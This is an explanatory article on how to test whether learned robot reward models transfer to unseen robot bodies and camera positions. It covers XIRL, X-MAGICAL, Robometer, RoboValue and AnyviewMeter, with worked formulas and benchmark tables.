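# Testing whether a learned robot reward transfers to new robot bodies and camera positions

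## What it means for a learned reward to transfer

A learned reward is a function, fitted to data (usually video), that scores how well a robot has done a task or how far it has got. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning, where a robot tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually changes its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to increase the total reward. Engineers traditionally write the reward by hand for each task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual recipe as a distance to the target plus a condition for success, such as a bowl resting on a plate with the gripper open. A learned reward replaces this hand-written formula with a network that takes in camera images and returns a score.

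The score is an estimate of how the task is going. The ground-truth reward is the true measure of success. Researchers read it from the simulator's internal state or obtain it from human judges, and the learned reward has no access to it. For a robot that must sweep three blocks into a marked zone, the ground truth might be the fraction of blocks inside the zone at the end. A robot trained on that number alone tends to learn slowly, since nearly all its early attempts score zero. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a signal about the final outcome also doesn't show whether a particular action moved the task forward, changed nothing or undid earlier work. These problems are why researchers are interested in learned rewards that track progress during the task.

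A robot's embodiment, or body, is its shape, joints, gripper and dynamics (how it moves when its motors push). In a video of a person, the embodiment is the hand or the tool it holds. A camera shift is a change in the camera's position, angle or field of view between training and test. Both kinds of change affect a learned reward through the pixels, and a new body changes more of the image than the robot's outline. *UniLatent* (2026), a paper on moving policies between robot arms, lists other things that change with a new arm or gripper, including how the robot hides parts of itself, the geometry of its contacts and the visibility of the objects it is handling. A network trained on finished tasks with one arm in the frame may therefore misjudge the same table when a different arm is in front of it.

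People say a learned reward transfers when it still works for a robot body or camera position that wasn't in its training data. "Still works" can mean several things, and much of the difficulty in testing the claim comes from confusing these meanings.

### Why reuse the reward and not the actions

Robots with different numbers of links do not share the fixed set of observations and actions that a policy assumes, as He and Xu (2026) observe in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*. An arm with four joints, for example, cannot directly use commands for seven. This makes it hard to copy a policy or recorded actions from one robot to another, which would otherwise be simpler than transferring a reward. Some methods work around the mismatch, but in their survey of 232 works, He and Xu judged the evidence thin for policies that handle objects with an unfamiliar arm and no data from it, because it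 covers only a few systems on a few pairs of arms. Ordinary video of people is even harder to copy from because it contains no robot actions.

Even a perfect translation of commands could carry over the wrong strategy. In *Robot See, Robot Do*, Zakka and Zeng (2022) give the example of moving pens between containers. A human hand gathers all the pens and moves them together, while a two-fingered gripper has to carry them one at a time, so their movements can't be sensibly paired. In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) filmed hands and household tools moving five pens into one cup and then another. A five-fingered hand took 10.8 seconds on average, and a pair of quick-grip clamps took 38.1.

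The hand and the clamps do share an objective, getting the pens into the second cup, and a reward can express it without specifying the movements. The new robot then works out its own movements by trial and error. This requires a new round of training for every body, which copying a policy would have avoided. Still, He and Xu count rewards among the things that remain useful where nobody can reliably recover the actions.

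### How XIRL turns video into a reward

XIRL (cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning) is an early and unusually clear example of a reward built to work on new bodies, with arithmetic that fits on a page. It is called "inverse" because it recovers a reward from examples of behaviour.

The reward is learned from videos in which several bodies do the same task successfully. The videos come without action data, body labels or marks showing which moments in different videos correspond. Zakka and colleagues ran their main experiments on X-MAGICAL, a simulated two-dimensional sweeping benchmark whose four bodies are three sticks of different lengths and a gripper.

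They first trained an encoder, φ, that turns an image into a vector (of 32 numbers in their experiments). The training objective, temporal cycle-consistency, comes from *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* (Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues, 2019). Videos of the same process share certain moments, whatever their speed or viewpoint. For example, every video of pouring includes the first touch of the container and the lift. If the encoder places matching moments close together, then going from a frame in video A to its nearest neighbour in video B, and from there to the nearest neighbour in A, should lead back to the original frame.

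Picking a single nearest neighbour is an all-or-nothing choice, which training by gradients cannot adjust. The method therefore uses a soft nearest neighbour, a weighted average of every frame in the other video. Let u_t be the vector for frame t of video A, and v_k the vector for frame k of video B. Then

α_k = exp(−‖u_t − v_k‖²) / Σ_m exp(−‖u_t − v_m‖²)

ṽ = Σ_k α_k v_k

so that frames of B close to u_t dominate the average ṽ. The return trip works the same way. Each frame k of A receives a weight β_k according to its closeness to ṽ, and the expected landing place is μ = Σ_k β_k k. The penalty is (μ − t)². If the trip starts at frame 20 and lands on average at frame 23, the penalty is 9; if it lands at frame 60, the penalty is 1,600. Dwibedi and colleagues also took account of how widely the landing places spread, whereas Zakka and colleagues kept the plain squared error. Training repeats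 this over many frames and many pairs of videos, including pairs that show different bodies.

An encoder cannot satisfy this objective by mapping every image to the same vector, because all the weights would then be equal and every trip would end in the middle of the video. But the objective requires only that the trip return to its starting point, so an encoder that consistently paired images with the wrong ones in video B would also satisfy it. Presumably the encoder learns the right pairing because the images have something in common, such as blocks in the zone, whichever body put them there.

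After training, the encoder stays frozen. The goal embedding g is the average vector of the last frames of all the training videos, and the reward for a situation s is

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

where κ is the average distance from the videos' first frames to g. Dividing by κ keeps the reward in a range that suits reinforcement learning. To see the formula at work, suppose the vectors had two numbers instead of 32, with g = (3, 4) and κ = 5. The three embeddings below are invented.

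| Situation | φ(s) | Squared distance to g | r(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No block moved yet | (0, 0) | 9 + 16 = 25 | −5 |
| Two blocks in the zone | (3, 1) | 0 + 9 = 9 | −1.8 |
| All three blocks in the zone | (3, 3) | 0 + 1 = 1 | −0.2 |

The reward reaches its maximum of zero when the image lands exactly on g. Because the rewards add up over time, a policy does better by getting close to g early and staying there. The reward does not depend on why an image is close to g.

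Any body can train on this reward, since computing it takes only an image. To test a new body, Zakka and colleagues trained the encoder on videos of three of the four bodies and then trained a policy for the fourth. The policies needed less experience to learn than those trained with the other learned rewards in the comparison. In X-MAGICAL, the policy receives the agent's position and orientation, along with each block's position and its distances to the agent and the goal zone. Only the encoder receives images, so an unfamiliar appearance can do harm only through the reward. The images are always taken from the same overhead viewpoint, so these results test transfer to new bodies but not to new camera positions. The encoder trains only on successes, whereas a policy mostly fails at the start of training, and Zakka and colleagues acknowledged that they were relying on the encoder to handle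 situations absent from its videos. They had not yet trained a policy on a physical robot.

Many of the reward models in use by 2026 are fine-tuned vision-language models. These are large networks that take in images and text, and developers train them further on robot recordings so that one model can score many tasks from written instructions. Robometer is a prominent example. A vision-language model can also be used as a reward without this further training. In *D&A* (2026), one that was only prompted scored 0.67 and Robometer scored 0.56 on a benchmark of 54 recordings that the paper's authors had collected. These models compute their scores quite differently from XIRL, but the claim that such a reward transfers is ambiguous in the same way.

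### Four claims behind one phrase

A body or camera is held out if it played no part in training, tuning or selecting the reward. For a held-out body or camera, "the reward transfers" may mean any of these:

- The encoder gives similar vectors to images of the same stage of the task, whichever body or camera produced them.
- The reward ranks recordings correctly, with successes above failures and more complete attempts above less complete ones.
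- Reinforcement learning can train a new policy on the reward, in the sense that the score climbs and the behaviour settles.
- The policy that comes out does the intended task.

Similarity between vectors is the easiest sign of transfer to check. Dwibedi and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which measures how well two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. They took pairs of frames from one video, found each frame's nearest neighbour in another video, and checked whether the neighbours came in the same order. Zakka and colleagues also computed tau, but only as a diagnostic, and judged their encoders by how well policies learned. That was sensible, because an encoder that returned the same vector for every frame would treat all bodies alike but could not rank the frames. An older method that they rebuilt for comparison needed an additional training loss and early stopping to keep its vectors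 from collapsing like this.

Ranking needs recordings of failures as well as successes, but no new training. Zakka and colleagues trained an encoder on the other three bodies, then plotted the reward over one successful and one failed attempt with the short stick. They found that the reward followed the ground truth closely. Two recordings illustrate transfer more than they test it. Even a large collection would contain only existing behaviour, not the new behaviour that reinforcement learning produces.

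Claims about training and about the finished policy therefore require different evidence. In the retraining test, researchers freeze the learned reward and use it to train a new policy with the held-out body or camera. They then score that policy with the ground-truth reward, which they did not use to train either the learned reward or the policy.

An invented example shows why scoring recordings is not enough to test a learned reward. Suppose we keep the sweeping task and the numbers from the table but add a new body, a wide flat scoop filmed from above. When the scoop does the task properly, its frames fall at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (3, 3), the same points as the sticks' frames at those stages, so the vectors match across bodies. The ranking is also right, because recordings in which the scoop leaves one block behind end at (3, 1) and score −1.8, below the −0.2 of a complete sweep. A researcher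 then trains a policy for the scoop, and during exploration the scoop stops on top of the empty zone. From above, a covered zone looks much like a zone full of blocks, and the encoder places the image at (3, 3.5). The squared distance to g is 0.25, so the reward is −0.05, which is higher than the reward for real success. As training continues, the score climbs and stays high, but the blocks never move. Scoring the recordings could not have revealed this problem because none of them showed a parked scoop, whereas the ground-truth reward reveals it at once.

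Real failures can be harder to spot, because the policy may get better at the task and worse in some other respect. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's score as the reward. On the starting policy's attempts, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time. Training on this score raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of failures where the robot opened a different drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left the rate of wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. The study was not about transfer to new bodies, so even without a change of robot, a reward can evidently rank attempts well and improve the success rate while also increasing a particular kind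 of failure.

A policy's success at a task is also weak evidence that its reward measured progress accurately, since success depends partly on how the robot explores, which learning algorithm it uses and how the environment behaves. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a reward's accuracy about progress and its usefulness for training as separate properties. A reward can improve a policy even if it measures progress inaccurately, and an accurate reward can be too sparse or too noisy to learn from.

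## Choosing robot bodies to hold out

A retraining test on a held-out body measures transfer to that body. How far the result applies to other robots depends on how the held-out body differs from the bodies in the training videos. A reward trained on a short stick and a long one may work well for a medium stick and badly for a hand. X-MAGICAL has only four bodies and one task, few enough to go through every choice of held-out body.

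### The bodies in X-MAGICAL

Zakka and colleagues designed the task as a flat, simplified version of sweeping up debris. Seen from above, three blocks lie in a row between the robot and a pink goal zone. The goal zone is at the top of the workspace, and the robot starts below the blocks. The height of the row, the gaps between the blocks and the robot's starting position change at random with every attempt. The ground-truth reward is the fraction of blocks inside the zone.

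The three sticks (short, medium and long) differ only in length. The gripper is a disc with two arms. All four can rotate and drive forwards and backwards. The gripper has an extra action that closes its arms, which otherwise stay open.

The bodies also move the blocks differently. The long stick can sweep all the blocks at once, whereas the short stick and the gripper often have to move them one at a time. Zakka and colleagues collected 1,000 successful demonstrations from each body, using policies trained on the ground-truth reward. On average, the long stick took 48 steps, the medium stick 60, the short stick 82 and the gripper 111. The number of steps also varied a lot between demonstrations by the same body, with standard deviations of 28 to 40 steps.

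In its main experiment, XIRL held out each of the four bodies in turn. It repeated the policy training with five seeds (random starting numbers) to show how much results vary by chance, and plotted average performance over the course of training. The policies learned at least as fast with XIRL's reward as with the ground-truth reward. The results are learning curves without a table of final scores, so it is hard to say exactly how much performance dropped for each body when its videos were missing from the training set.

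### Between the training bodies or beyond them

Holding out the medium stick tests interpolation, because two training bodies, one shorter and one longer, differ from it only in length. Holding out the gripper tests extrapolation, because no training body has its shape or its moving arms. The other two splits are harder to classify, because a body can be inside the training range in one respect and outside it in another.

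| Held-out body | Compared with the training bodies | Its mean demonstration (steps) | Training bodies' means (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium stick | Length between the short and long sticks | 59.9 | 48.0 to 110.8 |
| Short stick | Shorter than both other sticks | 81.7 | 48.0 to 110.8 |
| Long stick | Longer than both other sticks | 48.0 | 59.9 to 110.8 |
| Gripper | A disc with moving arms, against three rigid sticks | 110.8 | 48.0 to 81.7 |

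Holding out the short stick tests extrapolation in length but not in speed, because the slower gripper stays in the training set. Holding out the long stick tests both. Holding out the gripper is the most demanding of the four splits, because its shape is new and it takes about a third more time than the slowest training body. Its strategy is still partly represented in training, since the short stick also clears blocks one at a time. Testing whether a reward works for that strategy after training only on quicker ones would require removing both the gripper and the short stick from training and keeping the medium and long sticks.

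The gripper's extra action can affect XIRL's reward only by changing the image, for example when the arms close around a block. The action matters more once policy training starts, because the gripper can then try things that could not appear in any video of a stick, such as holding on to a block.

Test conditions may also differ between bodies. In X-MAGICAL, a policy has 50 steps to finish with the long stick and 100 with any other body. The gripper's demonstrations averaged 111 steps, so a gripper policy working at that pace would run out of time however good its reward was. A difference in final success between the gripper and the medium stick therefore shouldn't be attributed entirely to transfer. A fairer comparison is between two policies for the same body, one whose reward was learned from that body's own demonstrations and one whose reward was learned from other bodies' demonstrations.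 Zakka and colleagues ran experiments with both kinds of reward.

For the same reason, an average over the four splits is hard to interpret. A reward could do very well on the three sticks, fail on the gripper, and still have a decent average.

### Training on a single body

With three bodies in the training set, an encoder can learn that the robot's appearance varies while the finished task looks much the same. With only one, it has no other body to compare against or interpolate towards, so transfer is harder. Franzmeyer, Torr and Henriques (2022) tried this harder design on X-MAGICAL in *Learn what matters*. They picked the gripper and the long stick, which they considered the two most distinct bodies, and trained each on demonstrations by the other.

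Their method first works out which parts of the situation matter. It describes each moment by a state vector, a list of numbers giving the positions of the robot and the blocks. It then collects real pairs of moments, 15 frames apart in a demonstration, and false pairs made by combining two moments at random. For each number in the vector, it estimates how well the values at the two moments distinguish real pairs from false ones. Nine numbers stood out, consisting of two coordinates and a distance to the goal zone for each block. The reward increases as these nine numbers get closer to their average values at the end of the demonstrations.

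Policies trained this way scored near the maximum in both directions and did better than a version of XIRL that also learned from one body. Franzmeyer and colleagues then trained the gripper and the long stick from each of the other bodies, which covers six of the twelve possible pairings. Their method did better in all six. They had doubled the training time because the policies had not converged in the time originally allotted.

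These are good results for a single source body, but they don't test the visual part of the problem. The method keeps only the nine block numbers, which mean the same thing whichever robot pushed the blocks, so the reward no longer depends on the body. An encoder working from pixels has to find the blocks in an image that also contains an unfamiliar robot, which may be covering some of them. The comparison with XIRL has a similar limitation. Franzmeyer and colleagues applied XIRL to the full state vector, which includes the robot's position and orientation, so its lower score is weak evidence about the image encoder that Zakka and colleagues tested.

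Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions*, used X-MAGICAL's images, with the gripper as the test body. They pretrained networks on videos of either the gripper or only the other bodies, then trained a gripper policy on a small dataset that included actions and the true reward. The experiment therefore tests the transfer of an image representation, not of a learned reward, but it still shows why the choice of test body matters. Several methods learned something useful from videos of the gripper itself, but only their own method led to good performance after pretraining on other bodies, so a test on a familiar body would have missed much of the difference between methods.

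Some of the weaker representations had lost information about the robot's position, which is a serious problem for control. For a sweeping reward, that loss might be harmless or even helpful, judging by the nine block numbers. A benchmark result on how well representations transfer therefore can't replace a test of how well rewards transfer, even on the same bodies and videos.

### Changing the body by degrees

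X-MAGICAL includes straight sticks and a gripper, but no bodies in between. If a reward failed on the gripper, testers couldn't tell whether the round shape, the moving arms or the slower pace caused the failure. Its parent benchmark separated causes better, although it never changed the robot.

That benchmark comes from Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*. One robot with a gripper performs eight tasks, such as lining up blocks or sorting them by colour. All demonstrations of a task start from the same arrangement, called the demonstration variant. Separate test variants then each change one thing:

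- Jitter moves the robot and objects slightly.
- Layout places them anywhere.
- Colour and Shape change the blocks' appearance.
- CountPlus changes the number of blocks, along with their colours, shapes and positions.
- Dynamics alters friction and the strength of the motors.
- A final variant combines all the changes that apply to the task.

Toyer and colleagues scored each attempt from 0 to 1. Policies trained to copy the demonstrated actions averaged 0.64 on the demonstration variant. The average fell to 0.52 with new block shapes, 0.39 with new colours and 0.14 with new positions. A single test that changed everything would have shown that the policies failed, but not that position was the main problem. A learned reward might have quite different weaknesses from these policies, but testing each change separately would work just as well for rewards.

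For bodies, this approach would mean building intermediates between the stick and the gripper. One could be a disc with its arms fixed open, which has the gripper's shape but lacks its extra action. Another could be a stick slowed to the gripper's speed. If a reward trained on ordinary sticks worked on both of these but failed on the real gripper, the likely cause would be the moving arms or the combination of differences.

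Parakh, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *AnyBody*, built a graded series of this kind for robot policies. Their 18 simulated robots either reach for a point or push a block, and the held-out robot differs from the training robots in one of three ways:

- Interpolation keeps the structure and changes the proportions. In one test, the training robots are ten versions of the Panda, a common research arm, with rescaled links, and the test robot is the original.
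- Composition joins familiar parts in a new way, for example an arm and a tool that both appear in training but never together.
- Extrapolation introduces a new structure. In the hardest case, policies train on nine arms, most of them modelled on real ones, and then have to control another real arm, the WidowX.

Composition is a useful addition for real robots because laboratories often put a new gripper on an old arm. To measure how similar the test robots were to the training robots, Parakh and colleagues described each link by a vector of 48 numbers covering its shape, position and joint, then calculated the cosine similarity between test and training robots (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). The similarity was 0.80 and 0.76 for the two interpolation tests, 0.47 and 0.49 for composition, and 0.45 and 0.42 for extrapolation.

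The policies did well on unseen versions of a simple three-joint arm. In the reaching task, the best one scored about 64 on the training arms and 62 on the new arm, relative to random movement. On the WidowX, policies trained on the other arms essentially never pushed the block across. The order of difficulty was not perfectly regular: the Panda test was hard despite its high similarity, and one composition test went badly for reaching but well for pushing. "Interpolation" describes how a test relates to its training set, and Parakh and colleagues have shown that it doesn't guarantee an easy test.

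A researcher testing rewards could use the three categories unchanged. The similarity measure would need more work, because Parakh and colleagues deliberately left out differences in appearance. A black arm and a white arm with the same links would have a similarity of 1, but a reward computed from images might be very different for the two.

### Real hands, tools and robot arms

Zakka and colleagues also recorded X-REAL, the videos of pens moving between two cups. Its 93 videos cover nine bodies: three ways of using bare hands, plus ski gloves, kitchen tongs, lobster-claw costume hands, tweezers, a grabber for reaching things and quick-grip clamps. These shapes vary much more than those in X-MAGICAL. But the researchers trained the encoder on all nine bodies, so they held none out. They plotted the reward on separate videos of two of the bodies, the grabber and a five-fingered hand, and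 the plots looked sensible. For instance, when the hand left the pens in the first cup, the reward ended at roughly half its value for a finished task. The plots show that the encoder could handle new videos of bodies it had trained on, but the researchers did not train a policy.

The large reward models of 2026 cover many more robots, but a test on several bodies measures transfer to a new body only if at least one of them was held out of training. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* includes a benchmark of 1,117 real-robot videos from five bodies, and whether any of the five is new depends on the training data of the model being scored. *RoboReward* (2026), which trains vision-language models to grade robot videos from 1 to 5, presents its train-test split as a check on unseen tasks, so a claim about new bodies would need its own split.

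Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, criticised earlier reward models because their developers had mostly tested them on arms, camera angles or scenes that were also in the training data. Robometer's training set covers 21 robot bodies. For the test, the researchers collected 976 new recordings at three institutions with six bodies, counting human hands, three of which were not in the training set. On the successful ones, the correlation between Robometer's score and time was 0.94, compared with 0.92 on new recordings from familiar datasets.

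The score didn't fall, which is encouraging, but the new recordings differ in scene and camera angle as well as body, and half of the bodies were familiar, so the combined figure can't isolate the effect of a new body. The score rose slightly, so the new recordings may also have been easier. Liang and colleagues provide a clearer case of a held-out body. They used existing recordings labelled with Robometer's reward to train policies for the SO-101, a robot arm that was not in Robometer's training data. These policies succeeded more than twice as often as those trained with the best alternative.

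*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests new robot bodies separately from changes in lighting, clutter and scenery. Its benchmark has 15 simulated and 20 real two-armed tasks. The standard robot is replaced by a new one in each setting, from an ARX to a pair of UR5e arms in simulation and from an AgiBot Genie02 to an ARX in reality. The task goals stay the same throughout, and all scoring is done on recordings.

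The table gives two of their measures for some of the models that received no demonstrations of the tasks. The first is the percentage of pairs in which a success outscored a failure. The second is the correlation (times 100) between score and time in long, successful recordings where the scene repeatedly looks similar to how it looked earlier, so a model needs to remember what the robot has already done.

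| Model | Success above failure: standard body | New body | Progress with repeated views: standard body | New body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 90.0 | 91.5 | 90.5 | 81.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4 | 90.3 | 89.8 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.6 | 89.0 | 52.2 | 40.4 |
| Robometer | 81.3 | 85.4 | 2.4 | −7.6 |
| TOPReward (8B) | 67.0 | 73.6 | 39.1 | 81.1 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that recognising success transfers more readily than tracking earlier progress. The first three rows support this. But 13 of the 17 models in this part of the test separated successes from failures better on the new body than on the standard one, and TOPReward's second score doubled. An unfamiliar robot is unlikely to make judging easier, so the two sets of recordings probably differ in difficulty. If the new body's set is easier, it could hide a real loss from the change of body.

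The models' own training data may well have included UR5e or ARX arms, so these bodies may not be new to them. Liu and colleagues link Flora's good results to its training on diverse robots. The test is cleaner for a model that adapts to each task using one demonstration by the standard robot, because the adaptation, at least, doesn't include the other robot. One such model, ProcVLM, separated successes from failures about as well on the new body (84.0) as on the standard one (83.0), but its score for telling which instruction a video fulfilled fell from 59.7 to 48.5. The benchmark's training set includes a simulated ARX, so the real ARX would not be entirely new to a future model trained on the whole set.

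### From a list of differences to a claim

The choice of held-out body is best made before any training, starting from a list of the ways in which the available bodies differ. Five are worth recording for each body:

1. Size, such as the length of a stick or the reach of an arm.
2. Shape, including how much of the scene the body covers.
3. Actions, and what each one makes visible in the video.
4. Speed, measured by the length of successful demonstrations.
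5. Strategy, such as moving objects together or one at a time.

The next step is to write down the claim the test should support and choose a split that matches it. Someone who plans to use sticks of many lengths can hold out a middle length and one at each end of the range. Someone who plans to use an unknown gripper should hold out every body that resembles one, because with even one similar gripper in the training set, the test only measures interpolation. If the claim is about strategy, all the bodies that share a strategy should be held out together. If only one difference matters, the held-out body should match a training body as closely as possible in the other four.

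Once a body is held out, its data must not be used in any later decision about the reward. In XIRL, those decisions include setting the goal embedding and the scale κ, which both come from the demonstration videos. If the gripper is the held-out body, adding its final frames to the goal embedding would build the reward partly from examples of the body it is supposed to be tested on unseen.

X-REAL's nine bodies show how much the claim can vary within one dataset. None of these splits is among the published experiments.

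| Held-out bodies | Training bodies | What would be new | Claim that a good result would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen tongs | The other eight | A particular tool, at a speed within the training range | The reward works for one more tool among familiar ones |
| Quick-grip clamps | The other eight | A tool slower than any in training (38 seconds on average, against at most 30) | The reward works for this slower tool |
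| All six tools and gloves | Three ways of using bare hands | Shape and speed, since bare hands averaged 11 to 15 seconds and the rest 20 to 38 | A reward learned from bare hands works for these six bodies |

The last split is closest to the usual goal of learning from videos of people. Even so, any claim based on it should name the six bodies and not extend to robots in general. The claim should also state that these splits can test only whether the reward scores recordings correctly, because a person operates every tool in X-REAL and there is no robot on which to train a new policy.

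## Moving the camera separately from the body

A robot in a new laboratory often has a different camera position and a different gripper. If a learned reward fails there, either change could be the cause. If the reward works, the result shows that it handles that combination, but not how much each change degraded its performance.

X-MAGICAL can't test camera changes separately from body changes, because it shows every body from the same fixed overhead view. Moving its camera would help only a little. The scene is flat, so a tester could shift, rotate or zoom the image, but no viewpoint would put one block behind another. Zakka and colleagues also trained an encoder on real videos of people and used its reward to teach a simulated robot arm a pushing task. With this reward, the arm learned faster than with the simulator's sparse reward alone. But the body changed from a person to an arm at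 the same time as the images changed from real to simulated, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

### Four combinations of body and camera

The simplest design that separates the effect of the body from that of the camera has four tests. The numbers below are invented and give the percentage of recording pairs that a reward ranks correctly.

| | Camera from training | New camera |
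|---|---|---|
| Body from training | 95 | 88 |
| New body | 90 | 60 |

Changing only the body lowers the reward's score by 5 points, and changing only the camera lowers it by 7. If these losses added up, the reward would score 83 with both changes, but it scores 60, which is 23 points lower. This could happen if a wide gripper hid the blocks from a low side camera but a thin stick did not. The old overhead camera would show the blocks with either body.

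Zhang and colleagues describe robustness to viewpoint and transfer between bodies as separate tests. Running only those two would give reassuring scores of 90 and 88 but miss the drop to 60 when the body and camera change together. The combined test alone wouldn't show that the reward still works fairly well when only one of them changes.

The camera comparison can be much better controlled than the body comparison. Two synchronised cameras can film the same attempt, or a simulator can render it twice, so any difference in score must come from the view. Two different bodies never make exactly the same attempt, so it makes sense to calculate the drop in score from moving the camera separately for each body (7 points for the old one and 30 for the new one) and then compare the drops.

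A new camera may also be badly placed. To check this, a tester can train a second reward on videos that include the new view. If that reward also scores only 88 with the old body, the view is probably the problem, and the first reward has lost little in transfer.

The top-left cell should contain only bodies and cameras that appeared together in training. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward called DiTaR, which was trained mostly on three collections of robot videos. One collection, 38% of the training data, was filmed from the robot's head, and the other two were filmed from outside the robot. New videos of the first collection's robot filmed from outside would not belong in the top-left cell, because that body and that kind of view appeared in training only separately.

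### What a camera shift does to a goal-distance reward

In XIRL's reward, −‖φ − g‖² / κ, suppose a new camera adds the same vector δ to every image's embedding φ, while the goal embedding g still comes from the old camera. The squared distance becomes

‖φ + δ − g‖² = ‖φ − g‖² + 2δ·(φ − g) + ‖δ‖²

The first term is the old squared distance. The last term is the same for every state, so it lowers all rewards equally. This doesn't change which behaviour gets the most reward if every attempt lasts the same number of steps, but it could if a robot can end an attempt early. The middle term varies between states, so it can change which of two states has the higher reward.

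For example, take g = (0, 0), κ = 1 and δ = (−1.5, 0).

| State | Old embedding | Old reward | New embedding | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | (0, 0) | 0 | (−1.5, 0) | −2.25 |
| Unfinished | (2, 0) | −4 | (0.5, 0) | −0.25 |

For the unfinished state, the three terms are 4, −6 and 2.25, which add up to 0.25. That is now higher than the finished state's score, so a policy trained on this reward would learn to stop before finishing.

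In general, a better state a falls below a worse state b when

2δ·(φ_a − φ_b) > ‖φ_b − g‖² − ‖φ_a − g‖²

In the example, the left side is 6 and the right side is 4. Any shift of more than 1 in this direction would reverse the order. A shift of the same length in another direction, δ = (0, 1.5), would lower both rewards by 2.25 and leave their order unchanged.

The size of the change in reward is therefore a poor guide to the harm. With δ = (−2, 0), the finished state scores −4 and the unfinished one scores 0. The average is still −2, but the ranking is backwards.

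Li and colleagues altered the camera view in recordings of expert attempts and measured how much DiTaR and three other learned rewards changed. A shift in camera position changed DiTaR by 24% in one simulator and the others by 43% to 60%. On real videos, the figures were 4% for DiTaR and 10% to 61% for the others. DiTaR is clearly more stable, but we can't tell from these percentages whether any reward put the states in the wrong order. In one example with a zoomed camera, the average reward from ReWiND, a model that predicts progress, changed by 42% but still tended to rise as the robot pressed a button. Since a large change may do little damage, researchers should also report whether the reward still orders states correctly.

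A single δ also doesn't fully describe real camera shifts. A robot may block the view at one moment and not at the next, which makes δ depend on the state. The last term in the formula then varies too, which can also change the ranking.

### Recomputing the goal from the new camera

If δ is the same for every image, averaging the embeddings of finished tasks filmed by the new camera gives a new goal, g + δ. Measuring distances to this goal cancels the shift, so every distance returns to its old value.

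Recomputing the goal fails when the new view lacks information that the reward depends on. Suppose the arm hides the block both just before and just after the final push, and the encoder maps both images to (1, 1). The recomputed goal is also (1, 1), so the finished and unfinished states both score zero.

Recomputing g also weakens the test, because the reward then uses examples of the completed task recorded from the new camera position, so that position is no longer held out. A training body should perform the task in those examples so that at least the new body stays held out. Recomputing κ is unnecessary because it changes only the scale of the reward.

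It is best to report separate results for the old and recomputed goals, along with the number of images used. The second result supports a narrower claim, for instance that the reward works from a new camera given ten pictures of the finished task. A useful control is to repeat the test using the same pictures and an encoder trained only on general photographs. Zakka and colleagues included such an encoder among their comparisons. If it does equally well, the result is weak evidence that anything learned from the robot videos transferred.

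Some newer models take reference images as a normal part of their input. *Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its model ordered images from one demonstration, each labelled with a progress value. For a new image, the model assigns a probability to each reference image and averages the labels, weighted by those probabilities. A probability of 0.25 on an image labelled 40% and 0.75 on one labelled 60% gives a progress of 55%. Reference images taken with the test camera would give the model even more information than a recomputed goal, because they also show the intermediate stages.

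### AnyviewMeter's 17 test cameras

Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a much more detailed camera test in *AnyviewMeter*. They adapted a separate copy of Robometer, the large reward model discussed earlier, to each of four simulated tasks: picking up a cube, pushing a cube, stacking cubes and inserting a peg. Each task had 420 attempts for training, 60 for validation and 120 for testing. The attempts included failures and recoveries from mistakes, and the simulator supplied the true progress on a scale from 0 to 1.

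The training cameras covered horizontal directions (azimuths) up to 90° either side of a central direction. The 17 test cameras were:

- four in directions within the training range
- four at its edge and four further out, between 1° and 61° beyond the range
- four with a narrower field of view, of 26° to 32°
- one standard camera.

The table shows results from a single camera, before and after ordinary fine-tuning on images. The first number in each cell is the mean absolute error in progress, and the second is Kendall's tau, which measures ordering.

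| Task and model | Within range | Edge | Further out | Narrower field of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube, original | 0.202 / 0.57 | 0.204 / 0.48 | 0.194 / 0.56 | 0.216 / 0.48 |
| Picking up a cube, fine-tuned | 0.107 / 0.82 | 0.106 / 0.78 | 0.099 / 0.80 | 0.117 / 0.79 |
| Pushing a cube, original | 0.242 / 0.54 | 0.234 / 0.59 | 0.262 / 0.58 | 0.245 / 0.45 |
| Pushing a cube, fine-tuned | 0.074 / 0.82 | 0.097 / 0.78 | 0.163 / 0.71 | 0.074 / 0.82 |
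| Inserting a peg, original | 0.161 / 0.50 | 0.175 / 0.52 | 0.155 / 0.51 | 0.168 / 0.44 |
| Inserting a peg, fine-tuned | 0.059 / 0.78 | 0.089 / 0.73 | 0.112 / 0.69 | 0.052 / 0.79 |

Fine-tuning helped in every group, but its benefit depended on the task. For pushing, the error more than doubled from the familiar camera directions to the furthest ones, and for the peg task it nearly doubled. For picking up a cube, the camera direction hardly affected the error, so testing only that task would not have revealed the increase.

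AnyviewMeter also encodes the camera's position in the model's input. For each image patch, it adds six numbers describing the line from the camera through that patch. Three give the line's direction, d, and the other three give its moment, c × d, where c is the camera's position. The moment distinguishes between parallel lines. Computing these numbers requires a calibrated camera.

With a single camera, Tu and colleagues compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning only on picking up a cube. The error fell by 27% within the training range, by about 14% in both groups outside it, and by 21% for the narrower field of view. Geometry clearly helped, but its largest gain came on familiar directions, so it seems to have improved the model's overall fit more than its transfer. We also can't tell whether it would have prevented the losses on pushing and peg insertion, where transfer was harder.

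Predictions for the same state also varied less across cameras with geometry, with a standard deviation of 0.034 to 0.048, compared with 0.041 to 0.057 without it. Agreement needs to be considered alongside ordering, because a model that gave every state the same score would agree perfectly across cameras.

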